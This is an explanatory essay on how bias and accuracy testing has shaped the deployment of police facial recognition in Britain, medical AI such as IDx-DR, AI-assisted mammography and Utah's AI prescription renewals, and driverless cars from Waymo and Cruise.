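Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is different from identifying them. The objection was fair, since a product might match photographs of the same person well and still guess gender badly. Later in 2019, however, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a similar problem in matching. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

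### The American pauses

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon then barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not start until a national law governed its use.

Microsoft's case shows that fixing errors does not always lead to police sales. The company should have been the best placed to make them, having cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5 per cent almost two years earlier, but it held back because of how the police might use the technology, which better accuracy could not change.

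The pauses probably affected who supplied the police more than whether the police used facial recognition. American police could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed the law that Microsoft wanted. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that included facial recognition, and argued that the system was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

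### The Bridges judgment

British police have concentrated on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how it works. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with photographs on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score passes a set threshold, the system alerts officers, who look at both images and decide whether to approach the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone else.

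South Wales Police was an early user of facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued after the force used its cameras near him in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges. It held that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also faulted the force's assessment of the risks to people's data.

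The court's most important finding here was that South Wales Police had broken the legal duty of British public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality. The force had never tried to establish whether its software was biased by race or sex, although nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer would not reveal how it had trained the software, for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from making its own checks.

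The court did not object to scanning crowds as such. As Holgate and Farbey recount, it considered the cameras' effect on a passer-by who triggers no alert to be negligible, and held that this effect does not become weightier because many people experience it. After *Bridges*, a force that wanted to use the cameras needed clearer rules and some evidence about bias, which a credible test could supply.

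### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The evidence came from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) obtained government funding for a test in 2021. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for NeoFace, a product of the Japanese company NEC that both the Met and South Wales Police used.

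The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, most through agencies that supply film extras and the rest from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the participants mingled with the crowds at five live police operations, four in London and one in Cardiff, and each walked past the cameras about ten times. Mansfield later ran the recorded video against about 178,000 custody photographs, roughly 20 times as many as in any watchlist the police had used. This made rare errors easier to detect. Mansfield then scaled the error rates down to match watchlists of realistic size.

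At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version had recognised people on the watchlist 72 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, even with a smaller watchlist.

The figure of 0.6 is the default setting on NeoFace's similarity scale. It does not mean a match is 60 per cent likely to be correct, and a score of 0.6 on another company's product could mean something different.

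Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Suppose that 300,000 people pass the cameras over several operations, and 100 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. Mansfield's rates, using the same face detection settings throughout, give these results:

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94 | 6 | 195 |
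| 0.58 | 88 | 12 | 81 |
| 0.60 | 85 | 15 | 42 |
| 0.62 | 82 | 18 | Fewer than 12 |
| 0.64 | 79 | 21 | Fewer than 12 |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60 avoids 153 false alerts but misses nine more wanted people. The choice of threshold can't be purely technical, because someone has to decide how many innocent people the police may stop for each wanted person they find.

The threshold also affects how unequal the errors are. Mansfield estimated how often the software would wrongly flag people from each group if the Met used a typical watchlist of 10,000:

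| Group | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Asian men | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Black women | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 |
| Black men | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| White women | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| White men | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

Mansfield concluded that the software was equitable by gender and ethnicity at settings of 0.6 and above, and recommended that the police use those settings where possible. Mansfield counted a system as equitable if it made no errors, if differences between groups were not statistically significant, or if they were too small to matter in practice. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a small test.

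Only seven volunteers triggered a false match at a threshold of 0.6, too few for Mansfield's tests to show a significant imbalance. None of the seven was white, although white volunteers provided 45 per cent of the walks. If false matches fell on people at random, the chance of this would be about 1.5 per cent (0.55 to the power of seven). This rough calculation overstates the evidence because the pattern was chosen after seeing the data, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a significant imbalance as proof of equal treatment.

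The software also recognised 83 per cent of the Black women on the watchlist, compared with 90 per cent of the other people on it. This difference was not statistically significant, because the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent and Mansfield's cut-off was 5 per cent. Mansfield found a significant difference in false matches at settings of 0.58 and below, and warned that settings which allow more false alerts would probably produce them disproportionately among Black and Asian people.

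### From one setting to a general claim

When the study came out, Lindsey Chiswick, who led the Met's work on facial recognition, said that performance was the same across race and gender at the setting the force had been using. Her claim was stronger than Mansfield's conclusion, though she specified the setting. Later claims were broader. In Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, says the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory".

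Use of the technology grew quickly after the study. Between 2020 and 2022 the Met used its cameras on only a handful of days a year. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, counted at least 63 live deployments by British police in 2023 and 256 in 2024, when forces scanned nearly 4.7 million faces. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that the Met alone scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, which is in line with the earlier figures. By comparison, an estimated 132,000 people passed the cameras at the five operations in the laboratory's study.

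False alerts did not grow in proportion. At Mansfield's rate of one in 6,000, scanning 4.2 million faces would produce 700 false alerts. Police evidence that Holgate and Farbey summarise shows only 12 between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and four of these led to no contact with the person. One reason is that the Met had raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62, and then to 0.64 in July 2024. The true rate at 0.6 may also have been lower than the laboratory estimated. From January to early September 2024, mostly before the change to 0.64, the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces.

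The remaining errors may still affect some ethnic groups more than others. In its review of the year to September 2025, the Met counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. It said the numbers were too small to be statistically significant. A fair comparison would also need to allow for the ethnicity of the crowds and the watchlists. But the Met was using a threshold at which the laboratory had found no false matches and therefore no inequality. Errors occurred once the cameras had scanned millions of people, and the laboratory's result cannot show how they would be distributed among ethnic groups.

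### Essex Police and the wrong product

Essex Police relied on a test of software it did not use. The force used software from the Israeli company Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex nevertheless planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat different groups equally. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NPL's test of NeoFace. The qualifications attached to the NPL's finding had also been dropped.

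Essex Police carried out 77 deployments, the last in August 2025. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, revealed that the force had paused its use of the technology after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. It is unclear whether the criticism of the borrowed figure contributed to the pause.

The NPL tested Corsight's software that same month, reusing the 2022 video and 401 of the volunteers (National Physical Laboratory, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). Corsight's threshold scale is very different from NeoFace's, and some police operations had used a threshold of 55. At that setting the software recognised 89 per cent of people on the watchlist and, with a watchlist of 18,000, would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700.

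The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, but acknowledged that the seven false alerts, involving one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man, were too few to reveal differences between groups. At a threshold of 50, with 21 false alerts, the differences became significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the software would wrongly flag about one Black woman in 375 at this threshold, so the laboratory judged it not equitable. It judged the software equitable at the same threshold with a watchlist of 1,800, because errors would be about a tenth as common.

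*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a police summary of the test from Science & Technology in Policing, lists three thresholds that the laboratory assessed for fairness, 63, 55 and 50, but gives results only for 63 and 55, which passed. An officer who read only the summary would not learn that lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 could make the system unfair.

The system may recognise people less reliably on the street than in the laboratory. In another study, University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the cameras Essex Police was using. According to Biometric Update, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, compared with 89 per cent in the laboratory. Differences in cameras, lighting or photographs might explain the gap. False identifications were extremely rare, but the system was more likely to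 recognise men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. Black people on a watchlist may therefore face more police attention than others on it, even when the system makes no mistakes.

### Bias in the national database

Police also use facial recognition to search stored photographs. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and software searches for similar faces among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In the 2023 study, NeoFace always ranked the right person first in such searches, but the national database used a different system.

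Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that an NPL review found that system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs learned of the finding in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

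The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that the searches had become much less useful, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The public learned about the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office, the government department responsible for the police, published a later NPL study. At certain settings, the system had produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

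The forces had a serious reason to resist, because 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a possible lead, and some of the lost leads were presumably correct. Nobody has published how many, so outsiders cannot tell how much accepting the bias helped police solve crimes. Officers have to review any match before acting, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The number of innocent people officers questioned is unknown.

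A bad test result therefore changed the setting for about a month, but the searches never stopped. In the longer term, the NPL's work led the Home Office to buy a replacement algorithm. In December 2025 a spokesperson said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". The following November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described it as "highly accurate and without bias". The department expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

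### The 2026 court ruling

The next major legal challenge began with a false alert. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The match threshold at the time was 0.6. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court.

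The lawsuit had some effect before the judges heard it. The Met reviewed its policy, admitted that parts were unclear, and issued a new one in September 2024. According to Big Brother Watch, the new policy removed broad categories from the watchlists, such as victims and associates of other people on them. The Met also paid Thompson a settlement.

In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey rejected the challenge to the new policy. They found that the policy, unlike the rules in *Bridges*, set clear limits on why, where and against whom the police could use the cameras. The claimants had not asked them to decide whether the scanning was necessary or proportionate. Thompson intends to appeal.

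The court learned of the NPL's 2023 study mainly from a police witness. Nobody referred the judges to the study's text on bias, and they relied on Chiswick's statement that the study showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race, which the claimants had not challenged. The statement was accurate for thresholds of 0.6 and above, but it omitted the differences at lower settings and the small number of errors. These omissions probably did not affect the outcome, since the claimants had made no separate complaint under the equality duty. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) states that the judges were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful.

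Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the ruling strengthened the case for wider use, although it left major questions open. The court declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, south London, and did not fully examine whether police use the technology disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations. Winning on a narrow legal point can therefore lead to wider use, much as passing a narrow test can.

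### More vans and a new law

The government is paying for expansion while drafting stricter rules. The Home Office has invested £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. In June 2026 the Met announced that it would extend its use of the technology. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, who said policing would fail unless it could "keep pace with criminals through technology".

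In November the Home Office announced plans for a law on police facial recognition. It would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and let the police use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Police Reform Bill would contain the new framework, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

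The plans would make a test part of a legal licence. Until now, a test has mainly been evidence that a force could cite. The plans are also meant to increase the use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes the framework as supporting the adoption of new technologies while maintaining safeguards. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), a minister had already said that the government wanted to support adoption through clearer law.

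IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office is considering live facial recognition cameras at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law. Under the Met's policy, immigration offences can already justify adding someone to certain watchlists, so this would extend an existing practice.

### Did the test cause the growth?

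The best evidence that the 2023 test increased police use of facial recognition comes from South Wales. The force there largely stopped using live facial recognition after *Bridges*, in which the court criticised it for never checking for bias. The test addressed that objection, and the force cited the National Physical Laboratory's findings when it returned to regular use in 2023. The test also gave the Metropolitan Police evidence that nobody contested in the 2026 case. Without any test, both forces would have been easier to sue.

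However, the Met did not need the NPL's result to start using facial recognition. It had declared its system fully operational in January 2020, three years before the NPL reported, and the NPL collected its video at live police operations. Much of the growth also came in 2024 and 2025, after several other things had changed.

Politics and crime policy can explain much of that later growth. In 2023, Conservative ministers urged police forces to use facial recognition more. After riots in the summer of 2024, Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, promised wider use, and his government then paid for more vans. Rowley argued for expansion as a way to keep up with criminals. Ministers do mention independent testing, but they may be using it to defend a decision they had already made.

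The software had also become much better. It could find 89 per cent of the wanted people who passed a camera, up from 72 per cent, with far fewer false alerts. That would have given police a good reason to use it more even if no laboratory had published the figures. This reliability fix probably did more to increase use than the test that measured it. Fewer false alerts also made the cameras easier to defend to the public.

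Other forces' experience suggests that a relevant pass was neither necessary nor sufficient for police to use facial recognition. Essex carried out 77 deployments before the NPL had published any test of the force's software. Leicestershire Police has used facial recognition on stored images since 2015 but, as of March 2026, had never deployed live cameras, although it could have bought the product that passed in 2023. Forces also kept searching the national database after the NPL found it biased.

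If NeoFace had failed at 0.6, the Met could have raised the threshold to 0.64, as it did in 2024. At that setting, the laboratory saw no false matches in any group and the software still recognised 79 per cent of people on the watchlist. A failure would therefore probably have led to a stricter setting rather than an end to the scanning.

The test seems to have made the growth easier to defend and may have made some of it happen sooner, especially in South Wales, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Comparing monthly deployments between forces with and without tested software, matched for budget and crime rate, would give a firmer answer.

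Testing also led police to limit their use of facial recognition. Essex Police stopped using its cameras because of concerns about accuracy and bias, and the National Physical Laboratory's findings led the police to tighten searches of the national database for a short time. The Metropolitan Police's higher threshold spared some innocent people a false alert, although it is not clear whether the study prompted the change.

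### The benefits and the objection to mass scanning

Police justify facial recognition mainly by the people it helps them catch. The Home Office reports that permanent cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

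The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, though police might have caught some of them anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime, because the Home Office gives no figures for similar areas without them. Crime may have fallen in those areas too, and it often falls the following year in places chosen for their unusually high crime, whatever police do.

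At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions. The software had also correctly identified the other 79, so an accuracy test would count their alerts as successes. Some people will think these checks were worthwhile, while others will object to police stopping people who had apparently broken no rules, and better software would not settle that disagreement.

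Big Brother Watch (2023) objected more broadly to live facial recognition in its reply to the NPL's first study, calling it "suspicionless mass surveillance" that turns people into "walking ID cards". The objection is one of principle, since more accurate cameras would successfully check more people's identities. The group also complained about bias and about the technology wrongly flagging one person in 6,000. False alerts have since fallen sharply, which largely addresses the complaint about wrongly flagging people but not the objection to surveillance.

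Holgate and Farbey record that Carlo is concerned about police using the cameras at protests, and Page reports that she has avoided protests and public events where police deployed them. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Bridges* is the best reply to the general objection, because the system deletes an ordinary passer-by's data at once and nobody sees it. That reasoning is less persuasive about protests, because people may stay away if they distrust the deletion or fear that a later government will put protesters on the watchlist, and each person who stays away can discourage others from going.

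Not all the campaigners want a permanent ban. Liberty (2025), another civil liberties group, called on the government to stop the rollout until safeguards, transparency and oversight are in place. In 2026 Big Brother Watch asked for facial recognition to be limited to the most serious cases. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), the group complains that the technology has spread without specific legislation. The planned law would answer that complaint, but it would answer the objection to mass scanning only if Parliament also restricted the scanning, for example by limiting watchlists to people wanted for serious violence.

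## Medicine and driverless cars: uses opened by testing

Few people object in principle to software that finds eye disease early, or to a taxi that drives itself without hitting anyone. Their objections are mostly contingent, so a good test result should open these uses, and keeping out a system that works may cost people their sight or their lives. It is harder to say when the evidence is good enough for the permission it supports. Four features make a permission more likely to be deserved:

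- The test resembles the use, with similar people, equipment and conditions.
- Researchers measure what happens to people, such as injuries or missed cancers, and not only how often the software agrees with an expert.
- Permission grows in stages, so early mistakes affect few people.
- An authority can withdraw the permission, and is likely to hear about the problems that would justify doing so.

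### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if untreated. Screening usually requires a visit to an eye specialist. Only half of patients with poorly controlled diabetes get screened, according to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and software determines whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the picture.

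*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study that supported the system's authorisation. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at the kind of clinic that would later use the system. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the patients' eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images. The centre found more than mild disease in 198 people.

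IDx-DR detected 87.2 per cent of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the other patients (its specificity). The researchers had set targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent in advance. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly below the 85 per cent target.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The company could not legally sell it for this purpose before then, so passing the evaluation opened this use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have adopted IDx-DR. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, an unusual arrangement that gives it a reason to care about errors after the sale.

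The permission covers only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics have to use a particular Topcon camera. The FDA advised against using IDx-DR on pregnant patients, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, and those who have had certain eye treatments. The software does not screen for eye diseases other than diabetic retinopathy.

These limits matter because the same accuracy can produce different results in different groups. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 238 would have more than mild disease. IDx-DR would detect 208 of them, miss 30, and wrongly refer 71 healthy or mildly affected people. If only 100 had more than mild disease, it would detect 87, miss 13, and wrongly refer 84, so almost half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

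Results also depend on how experts define the disease. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, IDx-DR 2.0 had a sensitivity of 91 per cent under one grading standard and 68 per cent under another.

Doctors in the United States may legally use an authorised device outside its approved purpose, so the FDA's limits do not fully control what happens in clinics. Other countries set their own limits. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports how the system performed on inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre in Germany, who may differ considerably from people visiting a family doctor. Studying its performance there was better than assuming that the American result applied.

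The trial measured whether the software detected disease, not whether it saved anyone's sight. Patients who test positive still have to see a specialist and get treatment. Earlier detection makes this possible, so it is reasonable to infer that accurate software helps patients, but a clinic may gain little from it if patients cannot get appointments.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening came closer to measuring benefit. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to Lund University, the AI in this trial gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and the score determined whether a second did too.

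Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
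|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, help show whether software is finding dangerous tumours earlier or just detecting more slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. If it is finding dangerous tumours earlier, fewer women should have interval cancers. The rates that HealthDay (2026) reports imply about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it met that test.

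Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. This could be a large benefit where radiologists are scarce, even if the AI found no extra cancers. The trial did not establish whether fewer women die.

ecancer reports the researchers' view that the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, was more cautious in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, asking for evidence on later screening rounds and cost before making a strong case for widespread use. The trial's effect on policy is unclear. Denmark's capital region had already introduced AI into its screening programme in 2021, and Britain announced its own trial, of nearly 700,000 women, in 2025.

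Some summaries go beyond the trial's result. The doctors' reference service epocrates suggests that "AI-enabled single reading" may be a viable alternative to double reading. The trial kept two readers for the scans with the highest risk scores, so a hospital that dropped the second reader for every woman would be using a method the researchers had not tested.

Measuring outcomes in people also takes time. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software tested as Transpara 1.7.0. The full results came out more than three years after the last woman joined the study, and a hospital buying Transpara now will probably get a later version. That version may well be better, but the hospital has to rely on further tests or the manufacturer's assurances to judge that.

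### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah let AI renew prescriptions before the state had much evidence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements for a trial and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions.

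A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with an electronic record of prescriptions, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), states that the AI's treatment plans aligned with those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of cases. The figure comes from a study that the company's two founders co-wrote, which compared the AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The main diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases. The test did not closely resemble prescription renewal, because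 urgent care usually involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years is still suitable.

The agreement partly makes up for this by increasing the AI's independence in three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients.
2. Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients.
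3. Doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of the first 250 patients will be affected, and a 29 per cent chance that none of the first 1,250 will be. Fewer doctors would then be checking its decisions as more patients began to use it.

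Doctors' groups objected from the start. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the programme only once it was running, and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This was a good answer for the first phase, but it did not address the board's concern about renewals without a doctor's decision.

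TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months' results, which were encouraging but less striking than 99.2 per cent. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 for renewal. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of these recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. The AI sent the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who considered about 87 of the referrals too cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that, after a second review of disputed cases, at least one doctor supported 97 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew.

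Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the doctor might agree with it and both would be wrong. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and that evaluators should also look for missed problems and medication errors. Utah had received no reports of serious harm after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it lacked robust evidence of benefit.

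The criticism led to changes. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarised an article by health law scholar Michelle Mello, which noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an independent evaluation has since begun, the state has removed a drug from the list, and Mello is among its advisers.

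The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed further safeguards in May, including blood tests and regular doctor's visits for patients on some riskier drugs. It also proposed deleting terms of service under which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice and capped some claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office rejected the stricter option of renewing prescriptions only for patients who shared their full medical records or accepted a free online appointment. It noted that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew drugs with limited information, and that about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Keeping the AI out also carries a risk, because patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

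The same memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in chronic care, which is what Doctronic handles. The state therefore needs a clear standard for reducing human review, but the agreement lists measures for each phase without giving a pass mark. A second company, Legion Health, must exceed 98 per cent agreement in its first phase and 99 per cent in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91 per cent, or even its 97 per cent after second reviews, would not meet that standard if the state counted agreement in the same way.

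Doctronic was still in its first phase around August. Its chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the second would involve checking a 10 per cent sample of cases, although the agreement requires doctors to review every case. They also hope to add new drugs once the system has proved safe, and can adjust it to approve more renewals. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warns that agreeing to one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to far more of it than anyone intended. Bruce (2026) counted four pilots by October in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, and about 40 new proposals appear in the state's slides. Doctronic's results cannot show that those other systems are safe.

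### How driverless permits widen

California gives driverless car companies permission in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and putting the cars into regular use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Permits can also restrict a service to particular areas, speeds, hours and weather.

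In June 2022, for example, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco. The cars could carry paying passengers only at night, at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars sometimes got in the way of fire engines.

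California requires companies to submit evidence and certify that their cars are ready, but it does not set a crash rate they must beat. The stages still limit the damage if a company has been too optimistic, and they produce evidence from the streets where the cars will operate. Other states may require less. Arizona, where Waymo opened its first public driverless service in 2020, relies mostly on companies certifying that they meet its requirements.

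### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 in five areas, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The company compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided, from which it is possible to estimate the totals being compared:

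| Crash type | Reduction | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected with human drivers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 3 | 48 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 67 | 373 |
| Any injury | 82% | 155 | 862 |

These are large differences in outcomes that matter to people. They do not yet show how driverless cars affect deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over that distance at the national average rate.

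Waymo did this analysis itself, but an outside study supports its main conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, then counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

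Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though that figure is based on relatively little driving. A good record in one city is useful but incomplete evidence of safety in the next, which is a reason to widen permission city by city.

The study was independent but not a full audit, because the institute relied on crash reports that companies had filed and mileage that Waymo had volunteered. An auditor with access to the cars' logs could check both. The institute's president said the current data system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Waymo is already expanding, and NetChoice, an industry lobby group, says it provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities. With this growth, its total number of crashes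 could rise even if each mile became safer.

Crash figures also miss some dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. This was a serious fault whether or not a child was hit, but a comparison of injuries would not have revealed it.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise lost its permission less than three months after the commission widened it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

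The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the car's initial stop. Cruise disputed this, and later a law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following month.

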